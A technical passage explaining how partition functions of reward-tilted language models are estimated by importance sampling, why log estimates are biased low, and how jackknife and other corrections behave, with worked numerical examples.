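# Importance sampling estimates of partition functions for reward-tilted language models

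## The partition function of a reward-tilted language model

A reward-tilted language model is a probability distribution over text that combines an existing language model with a numerical reward. It multiplies the existing model's probability for each possible response to a prompt by an exponential of the response's reward, then divides by the sum of these products so that the probabilities add up to 1. This shifts probability from low-reward responses to high-reward ones. The sum is called the partition function Z, a term from statistical physics, and each prompt has its own Z. Reinforcement learning of language models very often aims at a reward-tilted distribution, but nobody can add up all the terms of Z for a realistic model. Researchers therefore estimate Z from samples, mostly by importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to estimate an average or a sum defined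 by another.

### From a language model to a tilted one

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, depending on the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of the steps:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

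The subscript marks the base model, the fixed model that the reward will tilt; many papers call it the reference policy. The probabilities at each step sum to 1, so the probabilities of whole responses do too, and an ordinary language model has a partition function of 1. It is also easy to sample a response from such a model and to compute the probability of any given response.

Now add a reward $r(x,y)$. It may come from a second network that imitates human preferences, or from a checker that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. The obvious plan is to train a policy $\pi$, the model under training, to earn as much reward as possible on average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what goes wrong: the best policy under that objective puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several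 if they tie. A perfect reward and perfect exploration would not help. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the base model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and the KL coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets how heavily it is penalized. All logarithms are natural.

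The best policy under $J$ has a closed form, and finding it takes a few lines. Put both terms under one expectation:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to 1. So define its sum, and the distribution that results from dividing by it:

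$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Substituting $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)$ for the denominator gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The reward-tilted distribution $\pi^*$, the target, is therefore the unique maximizer, and the objective's maximum is $V^*(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$, the soft optimal value. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives much the same proof, assuming $Z$ is finite. $Z$ is finite whenever the reward has an upper bound $r_{\max}$, because then $Z \le e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$.

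*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution in physics and to control theory, where Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) reached it independently. The paper notes that the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. Because the form has several origins, its notation varies. Here, the reciprocal $\lambda = 1/\beta$ measures the strength of the tilt, but some papers, including *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), write "β" for this $\lambda$.

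$V^*$ lies between the base model's average reward and the highest available reward. It can't be below the average because the base model is itself a candidate policy and its KL penalty is zero, and it can't be above the maximum because no policy can exceed that. A large $\beta$ moves $V^*$ towards the average, and a small $\beta$ moves it towards the maximum. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward for a prompt multiplies $Z$ by $e^{c/\beta}$ but doesn't change the target distribution, so a value of $Z$ means little unless we know what scale the rewards are on.

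### An example small enough to do by hand

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The base model gives each a probability of 1/2, their rewards are $\log 2$ and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The exponentials of the rewards are 2 and 1, so

$$Z = \tfrac12\cdot 2 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 = \tfrac32,$$

and the target gives the responses probabilities $1 / \tfrac32 = 2/3$ and $\tfrac12 / \tfrac32 = 1/3$. The optimal value is $V^* = \log\tfrac32 \approx 0.405$. Three policies, scored under the objective $J$:

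| Policy | Expected reward | KL from base model | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (1/2, 1/2) | 0.347 | 0 | 0.347 |
| Target (2/3, 1/3) | 0.462 | 0.057 | 0.405 |
| Always the first response (1, 0) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The policy with the most reward scores worst, because at this $\beta$ the KL charge consumes everything it gains.

### Why nobody adds up the sum

The sum has one term for every possible response. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020), an early work on reweighted language models, gives the count for a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, which is $50{,}096^{40}$ terms, or about $10^{188}$. Responses in current reasoning work are far longer. In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a 7-billion-parameter model write up to 8,192 tokens.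 The sum also generally can't be split into separate sums over individual tokens, as it can for an untilted model, because the reward applies to the finished text and may depend on all of it.

Lin and McCarthy (2022) proved in *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models* that for sufficiently expressive models that score strings without normalizing them, no algorithm, randomized or not, can approximate $Z$ reliably. They encode the halting problem in the sum, so that $Z$ takes one value if a given computer program eventually stops and another if it runs forever. This result does not apply to reward-tilted models with bounded rewards. Lin and McCarthy also show that $Z$ is computable for any model that only removes probability from an ordinary language model, and a tilt with a known maximum reward fits that description once one subtracts the maximum from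 every reward, which makes every exponential factor at most 1. The computation may still take impractically long. Even with a cap on length, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no randomized method can guarantee a good approximation for every expressive model in time polynomial in the length.

### Estimating Z by importance sampling

The definition of $Z$ already contains a way out. It weights each term by the base model's probability, so the sum is an average over responses from the base model:

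$$Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

One can estimate the partition function by drawing $N$ responses from the base model, scoring them, exponentiating the scores and taking the mean. This doesn't require any training or the probabilities of the responses.

The samples need not come from the base model. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be any distribution over responses, the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by $q$ gives

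$$Z(x) = \sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{q(y\mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[w(y)\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{q(y\mid x)}.$$

The ratio $w$ is the importance weight. It corrects for the proposal's habits: a response that $q$ produces twice as often as the base model counts half as much. With $q = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the two probabilities cancel and the weight is $e^{r/\beta}$ again. The estimate from $N$ samples is the average weight,

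$$\hat Z = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(y_i), \qquad y_i\sim q(\cdot\mid x).$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated experiments equals $Z$ at any $N$, including $N = 1$. The proof is short. The expectation of a mean is the mean of the expectations, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat Z] = \mathbb{E}_q[w]$. That expectation runs over the responses $q$ can produce, and for each of them the factor $q$ cancels:

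$$\mathbb{E}_q[w] = \sum_{y:\,q(y\mid x)>0} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The right-hand side equals $Z$ if no term is missing. This requires the support condition, which says that $q$ must give positive probability to every response that has positive probability under the base model. Otherwise, the estimate converges to a value below $Z$, and drawing more samples does not correct it. Xu and colleagues consider the condition a reasonable assumption for language models, which compute token probabilities with a softmax, whose outputs are never exactly zero. Practical samplers can still violate it. For example, nucleus sampling discards the least likely tokens at each step, so the estimate omits the responses that would have used them.

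In the two-response example, the average weight of two samples from the base model is 2, 3/2 or 1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its mean is 3/2, which equals $Z$. A proposal of (3/4, 1/4) gives weights of 4/3 and 2, with the same mean, $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac43 + \tfrac14\cdot 2 = \tfrac32$. A proposal that always picks the first response gives a weight of 1 every time, so the estimate is always 1 instead of 3/2. If the proposal is the target itself, (2/3, 1/3), both weights equal 3/2, and one sample gives $Z$ exactly.

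In general, when the proposal equals the target, every weight equals $Z$ and the variance is zero, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) note in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. The target itself can't serve as the proposal, because computing its probabilities requires $Z$. But a policy partway through training should be closer to the target than the base model is, and training already draws samples from it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses the current policy $\pi_\theta$ as the proposal, with weights $(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta)\,e^{R}$, where $R$ is the total reward and already incorporates $\beta$.

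Although $\hat Z$ is unbiased, a single estimate can be far from the true value. The likely size of the error depends on the number of samples and the spread of the weights. Most applications use $\log\hat Z$, which is too low on average even though $\hat Z$ is unbiased.

### Rewards of 0 or 1

Much of the recent work on reasoning uses a checker that returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The exponential then takes only two values, $e^{1/\beta}$ and 1. If $p$ is the pass rate, the probability that a response from the base model is correct, then

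$$Z = p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p) = 1 + p\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right).$$

With base-model samples, estimating $Z$ is therefore the same job as estimating a pass rate. (Some experiments, including those of Xu and colleagues, score answers as +1 and −1. That doubles the gap between right and wrong, so the target is the one that 0/1 rewards would give at half the $\beta$.)

$Z$ and $V^*$ depend strongly on $\beta$. For a hard problem that the base model solves with probability $p = 0.01$, the formula gives $Z \approx 1.017$ and $V^* \approx 0.017$ at $\beta = 1$, close to the average reward of 0.01. At $\beta = 0.05$, a value Xu and colleagues use in simulations, a correct response has a weight of $e^{20}$, about 485 million. $Z$ is then about 4.9 million and $V^*$ about 0.77, although the base model's average reward is still 0.01.

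In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) take as their target the base model with all wrong answers removed and the correct ones left in their original proportions. The reward factor is then 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, instead of $e^{1/\beta}$ and 1, so the partition function is $p$. They prove that the tilted target converges to the filtered one as $\beta$ goes to zero. The tilted $Z$ grows without bound, but in the limit the two partition functions differ only by the constant factor $e^{1/\beta}$, because dividing the tilted $Z$ by it gives $p + (1-p)e^{-1/\beta}$, which tends to $p$. The two targets differ on a problem the base model never solves. There the tilted $Z$ is 1 and the tilted target is the base model unchanged, while the filtered target is undefined because its partition function is 0.

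### What Z is for

Much of reinforcement learning does not require computing $Z(x)$. In the identity $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy $\pi$, so gradient ascent on $J$ moves $\pi$ towards the target $\pi^*$ whatever the value of $Z(x)$.

Knowing how far away the target still is takes more. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) writes the identity the other way round:

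$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \beta\log Z(x) - J(\pi).$$

Samples from the policy are enough to estimate $J$, but calculating the divergence also requires $\log Z$. Any error in $\log Z$ carries over unchanged to the estimated divergence, so a low estimate makes the policy look closer to the target than it is. It can even make the estimated divergence negative, although the true divergence cannot be. Zhao and colleagues therefore bound $\log Z$ from both sides, and use the bounds to judge how well different methods sample from their targets.

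Other methods fit the policy to the target by regression. Taking logarithms in the definition of $\pi^*$ gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x),$$

and one can train a policy to match the right-hand side by least squares. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, do so with the equation multiplied through by $\beta$, so that $V^*$ appears in place of $\log Z$. They point out that with the exact $V^*$ the loss is zero at the target whichever distribution the training responses come from, which makes the approach attractive when samples are old or come from another model. With a wrong value $\hat Z$ the regression asks for the impossible: the probabilities it prescribes sum to $Z/\hat Z$. An estimate at half the true value tells the policy to find a total probability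 of 2.

$Z$ also determines how much each prompt counts when the aim is to minimize the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which penalizes a policy for giving low probability to responses that the target favours. The gradient weights each sampled response by $\pi^*/\pi_\theta$, which equals $w/Z(x)$ when the policy is the proposal. The average of $w$ is $Z(x)$, so without the division each prompt would be weighted in proportion to its partition function. Under a filter on correct answers, a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 would get fifty times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.01. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) estimates a separate $Z$ for each prompt from a batch of policy samples and divides by it.

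Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, also used the partition function to estimate how difficult a prompt is. With rewards of 0 or 1, applying the identity to the base model gives $p = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $p$ is the base model's pass rate. They proved a relation of this form for a normalizer learned during training, with the policy from just before each update as the base model and the current policy in place of the target. The KL term stayed below 0.004 in their measurements, so they dropped it, estimated the pass rate as $\beta\log Z$, and chose prompts with a predicted pass rate near one half. This approximation depends on small updates. It can fail badly for the exact target, as in the hard problem above, where $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77 and the pass rate is 0.01.

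Methods that learn from pairs of responses need no $Z$ at all. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, judged the partition function expensive to estimate and started from the same equation, solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Their method, DPO, uses the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels.

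## Why estimates of log Z come out too low

The usual estimate of $\log Z$ is the logarithm of the average importance weight,

$$T_N = \log\hat Z = \log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w(y_i)\right).$$

This is the log-mean-exp estimate. It is too low on average, whatever the number of samples, unless every weight is the same.

In the two-response example, two base-model samples gave an average weight of 2, 3/2 or 1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The logarithms of these averages are 0.693, 0.405 and 0, and their probability-weighted mean is 0.376, which is below the true $\log Z$ of 0.405. Overshooting $Z$ by 1/2 raises the logarithm by 0.288, but undershooting by the same amount lowers it by 0.405, so the errors cancel on average in the estimate of $Z$ but not in its logarithm.

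The general statement is Jensen's inequality: for a function whose graph bends downwards, as the logarithm's does, the average of the function's values is at most the function of the average. For the logarithm the proof takes one line. Every positive number $u$ satisfies $\log u \le u - 1$. Put $u = \hat Z/Z$ and take expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log\hat Z] - \log Z \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat Z]}{Z} - 1 = 0.$$

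Equality holds only if $\hat Z$ always equals $Z$, which requires all the weights to be equal, as they are when the proposal is the target.

Besides being biased low, $\log\hat Z$ rarely exceeds $\log Z$ by much. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2016) uses Markov's inequality to show that the probability of $\log\hat Z$ exceeding $\log Z$ by more than $b$ is below $e^{-b}$. The probability of an overestimate by more than 5 is therefore below 1/148 for any proposal, but no such guarantee limits underestimates. The same paper notes that, for quantities that range over many orders of magnitude, nearly all estimates of $Z$ are usually too small, and very rare, enormous ones bring the average up to $Z$.

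### The size of the bias

Write the estimate as $\hat Z = Z(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the relative error. Its mean is zero, because $\hat Z$ is unbiased. Its variance is the relative variance of the weights, $\mathrm{CV}^2 = \mathrm{Var}(w)/Z^2$, divided by $N$, because averaging $N$ independent weights divides the variance by $N$. When $\varepsilon$ is small,

$$\log\hat Z = \log Z + \log(1+\varepsilon) \approx \log Z + \varepsilon - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

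Taking expectations removes the middle term and leaves

$$\log Z - \mathbb{E}[\log\hat Z] \approx \frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{2N}.$$

In *DISA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give this formula for reward-tilted language models, but the formula is older. In *Debiasing Evidence Approximations*, Nowozin (2018) analysed the same estimate for latent variable models, which compute the probability of a data point by averaging over hidden variables, and showed that the bias is of order $1/N$.

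In the two-response example, the variance of a weight is 1/4 and $Z^2$ is 9/4, so $\mathrm{CV}^2 = 1/9$. With two samples, the formula gives a bias of 0.028, and the true bias is 0.029.

Where the formula works, the bias is much smaller than the random error of a single estimate. The standard deviation of $\log\hat Z$ is roughly $\sqrt{\mathrm{CV}^2/N}$, and the bias is half the square of that. If $\mathrm{CV}^2/N$ is 0.04, the random error is typically about 0.2 and the bias is only 0.02. The bias starts to matter when estimates are averaged over many prompts. Over a thousand prompts, the random error of the average falls to about 0.006, but the bias is still 0.02.

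### More samples never lower the average estimate

The average value of $T_N$ can rise or stay level as $N$ grows, but it never falls. To see why, take $N$ weights and leave them out one at a time. This gives $N$ smaller averages, each over $N-1$ weights, and the mean of those smaller averages is the average of all $N$. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the full average is at least the mean of the logarithms of the smaller ones. Each of those is an ordinary estimate from $N-1$ samples, so in expectation

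$$\mathbb{E}[T_N] \ge \mathbb{E}[T_{N-1}].$$

Burda and colleagues used this property in 2015 to train image models on increasingly tight lower bounds. In *SUMO* (2020), Luo, Beatson and colleagues used it to build an unbiased estimate of the logarithm.

The mean-log estimate behaves quite differently. It takes the logarithm of each weight first and averages afterwards:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \log w(y_i).$$

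This reordering avoids very large numbers, but its expectation is $\mathbb{E}[T_1]$ at every $N$. More samples therefore reduce its variance but not its bias relative to $\log Z$. Wang and colleagues approximate that bias as $\mathrm{CV}^2/2$, which is the earlier formula without the $N$.

The bias of the mean-log estimate also has an exact form. The definition of the target gives $w(y) = Z\,\pi^*(y\mid x)/q(y\mid x)$, so

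$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log w] = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The right-hand side times $\beta$ is $J(q)$, the KL-penalized objective evaluated at the proposal. A mean-log estimate therefore measures how good the proposal is as a policy, and equals $\log Z$ only if the proposal is the optimal policy. With base-model samples, the estimate is the average reward divided by $\beta$.

This also bounds the size of the log-mean-exp estimate's bias, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)$ for one sample and cannot grow as $N$ increases. If $\mathrm{CV}^2/(2N)$ exceeds that divergence, the formula no longer describes the actual bias.

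### Eight samples on a hard problem

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the base model's pass rate is $p = 0.01$, and $\beta = 0.2$. A correct response then has a weight of $e^5 \approx 148.4$ and a wrong one has a weight of 1. The partition function is

$$Z = 1 + 0.01\,(e^5 - 1) \approx 2.474, \qquad \log Z \approx 0.906.$$

Now draw eight responses from the base model. With $k$ correct ones among them, the estimate is $\log(1 + 147.4\,k/8)$:

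| Correct responses | Probability | $\hat Z$ | $\log\hat Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.3% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.5% | 19.4 | 2.97 |
| 2 | 0.26% | 37.9 | 3.63 |
| 3 or more | 0.005% | 56.3 or more | 4.03 or more |

The average of $\hat Z$ over these outcomes is 2.474, which equals $Z$. The average of $\log\hat Z$ is 0.231, about a quarter of the true value, 0.906. In terms of the soft optimal value $V^* = \beta\log Z$, the true value is 0.18 and the average estimate is 0.05. No individual run comes close to the true value either, because the estimate of $\log Z$ is 0 in about twelve runs out of thirteen and about 3 or more in the rest.

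The approximation is poor here. The variance of a weight is $p(1-p)(e^5-1)^2 \approx 215$, so $\mathrm{CV}^2 \approx 35.1$ and the predicted bias is $35.1/16 \approx 2.2$, while the true bias is 0.675. A bias of 2.2 is impossible in this problem because every weight is at least 1, so the estimate of $\log Z$ is never negative and the bias cannot exceed $\log Z$. Adding 2.2 to the average estimate would give 2.43, which is farther from $\log Z$ than the uncorrected average.

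Direct calculation over the possible numbers of correct responses shows how the two figures come together as $N$ grows:

| Samples $N$ | Average of $\log\hat Z$ | True bias | $\mathrm{CV}^2/(2N)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 17.6 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 2.20 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first row is also the average of the mean-log estimate at every $N$. A thousand samples would leave it at 0.05.

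The derivation assumes a small relative error, so the formula can be trusted only when $\mathrm{CV}^2/N$ is well below 1. This ratio is 4.4 at $N = 8$ and 0.35 at $N = 100$. The prediction is already good at $N = 100$, slightly better than the ratio would suggest, because the next terms in the expansion happen to partly cancel.

Formal proofs instead assume that certain moments of the weights are finite, as *On the Asymptotics of Importance Weighted Variational Inference* (2025) notes in reviewing the earlier theory. When rewards are bounded and samples come from the base model, the weights are bounded, so these conditions hold automatically. They hold even in the example at $N = 8$, where the formula is off by a factor of three. The theorems describe what happens as $N$ goes to infinity, and $\mathrm{CV}^2$ is needed to judge how large $N$ must be before the formula is accurate.

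For finite samples, *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) proves that the bias is at most the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to the variance of the weights divided by the number of samples. The second accounts for the chance that the whole average comes out far too low, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. In the hard problem above, the average usually does come out far too low.

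This bias is hard to detect from the samples. When all eight responses fail, all eight weights equal 1, so the measured variance is zero. A researcher who computes $\mathrm{CV}^2$ from those samples would conclude that the estimate has no bias.

### Residual energy-based text models

The bias began to matter in practice for language models in 2020, when *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* reported a standard evaluation score that requires $\log Z$. The paper kept a trained language model fixed and multiplied its probability for each continuation $y$ of a prompt $x$ by $e^{-E(x,y)}$, where a second neural network computes the energy $E$. This is a reward-tilted language model with reward $-E$ and $\beta = 1$.

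The second network was trained as a classifier to give low energy to continuations written by people and high energy to those generated by the base model. Its advantage over an ordinary language model is that it reads the finished text in both directions before scoring it. In theory, a perfect classifier would make $Z$ exactly 1 for every prompt, because the corrected probabilities would match those of real text and so already sum to 1. Nobody can guarantee a perfect classifier, so $Z$ still needed estimating.

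Researchers compare language models by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token on real text. A perplexity of 15 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. The log-probability of a continuation under the combined model is

$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) - E(x,y) - \log Z(x).$$

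If the estimate of $\log Z$ is too low, this log-probability comes out too high and the perplexity too low. The usual bias therefore makes the new model look better than it is, and a fair comparison with ordinary language models, for which $\log Z = 0$ exactly, needs some safeguard against it.

The paper's answer was a two-sided estimate. The lower side is $T_N$, computed from samples of the base model. The upper side combines it with an estimate from one sample fewer:

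$$U_N = (2N-1)\,T_N - 2(N-1)\,T_{N-1}.$$

These coefficients follow from the bias formula. Let $a = \mathrm{CV}^2/2$, and suppose the average of $T_N$ is $\log Z - a/N$ for every $N$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[U_N] = \log Z - \frac{(2N-1)\,a}{N} + 2a = \log Z + \frac{a}{N}.$$

The upper side should overshoot by as much as the lower side falls short. To reduce noise, the paper computes $T_{N-1}$ by leaving out each sample in turn and averaging the results. It proves that the true value lies between the two expectations once $N$ is large enough, and it stresses that the guarantee is only asymptotic. (The theorem as printed has $Z$ where it means $\log Z$.)

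The experiments used two collections of English text: CC-News, with about 16 billion words of news, and the Toronto Book Corpus, with about half a billion words of fiction. Each model read 120 tokens and assigned probabilities to the next 40. The two-sided estimates used 100,000 samples. For the models built on a 24-layer base, the test perplexities were:

| Model | CC-News | Toronto Book Corpus |
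|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 14.89 | 18.14 |
| One larger ordinary language model | 13.92 | 18.24 |
| Base plus left-to-right energy network | 13.81–13.82 | 17.46–17.48 |
| Base plus bidirectional energy network | 12.38–12.42 | not reported |
| Base plus larger pretrained bidirectional network | 12.10–12.16 | 15.17–15.22 |

The larger ordinary model had about as many parameters as the base and the first bidirectional network combined, so comparing 13.92 with 12.42 on CC-News is fair. The last model started from RoBERTa-Large, which was trained on additional data.

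The perplexity ranges are narrow, but that is weak evidence that they contain the true values, as the hard problem shows. Over 40 tokens, an error of $\delta$ in $\log Z$ multiplies the perplexity by $e^{\delta/40}$, so the range from 12.38 to 12.42 corresponds to a gap of about 0.13 between the two estimates of $\log Z$.

With $p = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $N = 8$, the average of $T_8$ is 0.2310 and the average of $T_7$ is 0.2115. The upper side therefore averages

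$$15 \times 0.2310 - 14 \times 0.2115 \approx 0.50,$$

which is below the true value of 0.906. (The figure uses unrounded averages.) The supposed upper bound is a second underestimate. Individual runs are worse still. When all eight samples fail, both sides equal 0, and the interval has no width at all. With one correct response, the interval runs from 2.97 to 6.60. There is no outcome of the eight samples for which the interval contains the true value.

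With more samples, the upper estimate starts to work as intended, averaging 0.94 at $N = 32$ and 1.04 at $N = 100$, both above 0.906. These are averages over many repetitions, so a single run can still miss on either side. An upper bound in expectation that holds at every sample size requires something more, such as exact samples from the target distribution.

The 2020 paper found that the upper estimate became very stable beyond 20,000 samples, but warned that both estimates might be biased even as the gap between them closed. It also checked the estimates against exact values at the last of the 40 positions, where only one token remains and all 50,096 possibilities can be added up. With 20,000 samples, the estimates agreed closely with the exact perplexity. The last position is the easiest, though, because estimates for earlier positions have to cover all the ways the text could continue.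 The gap between the upper and lower estimates was wider at those earlier positions.

To overturn the main result, the estimates of $\log Z$ would have to be too low by about 4.6 on average, which would raise the bidirectional model's perplexity from 12.42 to the larger ordinary model's 13.92. On a typical prompt, the true $Z$ would then be nearly a hundred times the estimate, with almost all of it coming from continuations that 100,000 samples had missed. That seems unlikely when a classifier is correcting a good language model, although the samples cannot rule it out. The ranking of the models is probably right, but the second decimal place of the ranges is less reliable.

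### Corrections and their price

The upper side $U_N$ overshoots on purpose. A small change in its coefficients aims at $\log Z$ itself. This is the jackknife, a general statistical method for removing bias by recomputing an estimate with each data point left out. Again suppose that $T_N$ averages $\log Z - a/N$. Then $N T_N$ averages $N\log Z - a$, and $(N-1)\,T_{N-1}$ averages $(N-1)\log Z - a$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves exactly $\log Z$. In practice the correction uses the mean of all the leave-one-out estimates:

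$$T_N^{\mathrm{jack}} = N\,T_N - \frac{N-1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N T_{N-1}^{(-i)},$$

where $T_{N-1}^{(-i)}$ is the estimate without sample $i$. The method needs no new samples and almost no extra computation. Nowozin extended it to a family of corrections that reduce the bias to order $1/N^{m+1}$ for any chosen $m$ below $N$; the formula above is the case $m = 1$, with a bias of order $1/N^2$.

According to *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018), these corrections all increase variance and lose the lower-bound property. An uncorrected estimate is known to be low on average, but the error left after correction could be in either direction.

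On the hard problem with eight samples, the jackknife raises the average estimate from 0.23 to 0.37, which removes about a fifth of the bias, but it also raises the standard deviation from 0.80 to 1.27. When exactly one response is correct, the plain estimate of 2.97 is already far too high, and the jackknife raises it to 4.78. When none is correct, all the leave-one-out estimates are 0, and so is the corrected estimate. For a single prompt, the correction therefore makes the estimate less accurate overall, with the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and variance, growing from 1.05 to 1.38.

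*Bias Correction with Jackknife, Bootstrap, and Taylor Series* (2017) gives a theoretical reason for caution about the jackknife. It studies estimates of a function of a probability $p$ from $n$ yes-or-no trials, as with rewards of 0 or 1. For the function $-p\log p$, it proves that the jackknife's worst-case bias over all values of $p$ is at least of order $1/n$. The bias does fall faster than $1/n$ for each fixed $p$ as $n$ grows, but at any given $n$ there are values of $p$ for which this improvement has not yet appeared. The function $-p\log p$ is infinitely steep at $p = 0$, whereas the function for a tilted model, $\log(1 + p(e^{1/\beta}-1))$, has a finite but potentially large slope there of $e^{1/\beta} - 1$, which is about 147 at $\beta = 0.2$.

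*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless uses the jackknife to train a language model policy so that its reward survives later fine-tuning. The method optimizes the policy's reward under the worst change that stays within a limited KL divergence. The worst case is again a tilted distribution, but tilted towards low reward. The training objective contains $-c\log Z$, where $Z$ is the policy's average of $e^{-r/c}$ and $c$ is a positive constant. A low estimate of $\log Z$ makes this objective too high, so the policy looks more robust than it is. The algorithm already samples a group of responses for each prompt, and it applies the jackknife formula to that group.

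*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses the jackknife for a related task, sampling from a language model whose probabilities have been raised to a power. There the correction applies to estimated next-token probabilities. The paper argues that the correction reduces the number of sampled continuations needed to bring the bias below $\epsilon$, from proportional to $1/\epsilon$ to proportional to $1/\sqrt\epsilon$. For a bias of 0.01, that would mean 10 samples instead of 100, ignoring constants. Those constants depend on the spread of the weights and can matter a lot, as the hard problem shows.

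A more direct correction estimates the bias and adds it back. *Planning under Noise with Neural Operators* (2026) computes the sample variance $s^2$ of the weights and uses

$$\log\hat Z + \frac{s^2}{2N\hat Z^2}.$$

For weights between fixed positive bounds, the remaining bias is of order $1/N^2$, the same as for the jackknife. With positive weights, $s^2$ is never more than $N\hat Z^2$, so this correction never adds more than 1/2 and can't repair a large bias. In the hard problem, it raises the average estimate only from 0.23 to 0.27, because it too adds nothing in the 92% of runs where every response fails.

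It is possible to remove the bias completely. Luo and colleagues start from the fact that the average of $T_k$ climbs to $\log Z$ as $k$ grows. Their starting point is to write the limit as a first estimate plus an infinite series of improvements:

$$\log Z = \mathbb{E}[T_1] + \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k], \qquad \Delta_k = T_{k+1} - T_k.$$

Nobody can compute infinitely many terms, so the method stops at a random point $K$ and scales up the terms it does compute. A term that the method reaches with probability 1/10 counts ten times when it appears:

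$$\hat L = T_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\Delta_k}{\Pr(K\ge k)}.$$

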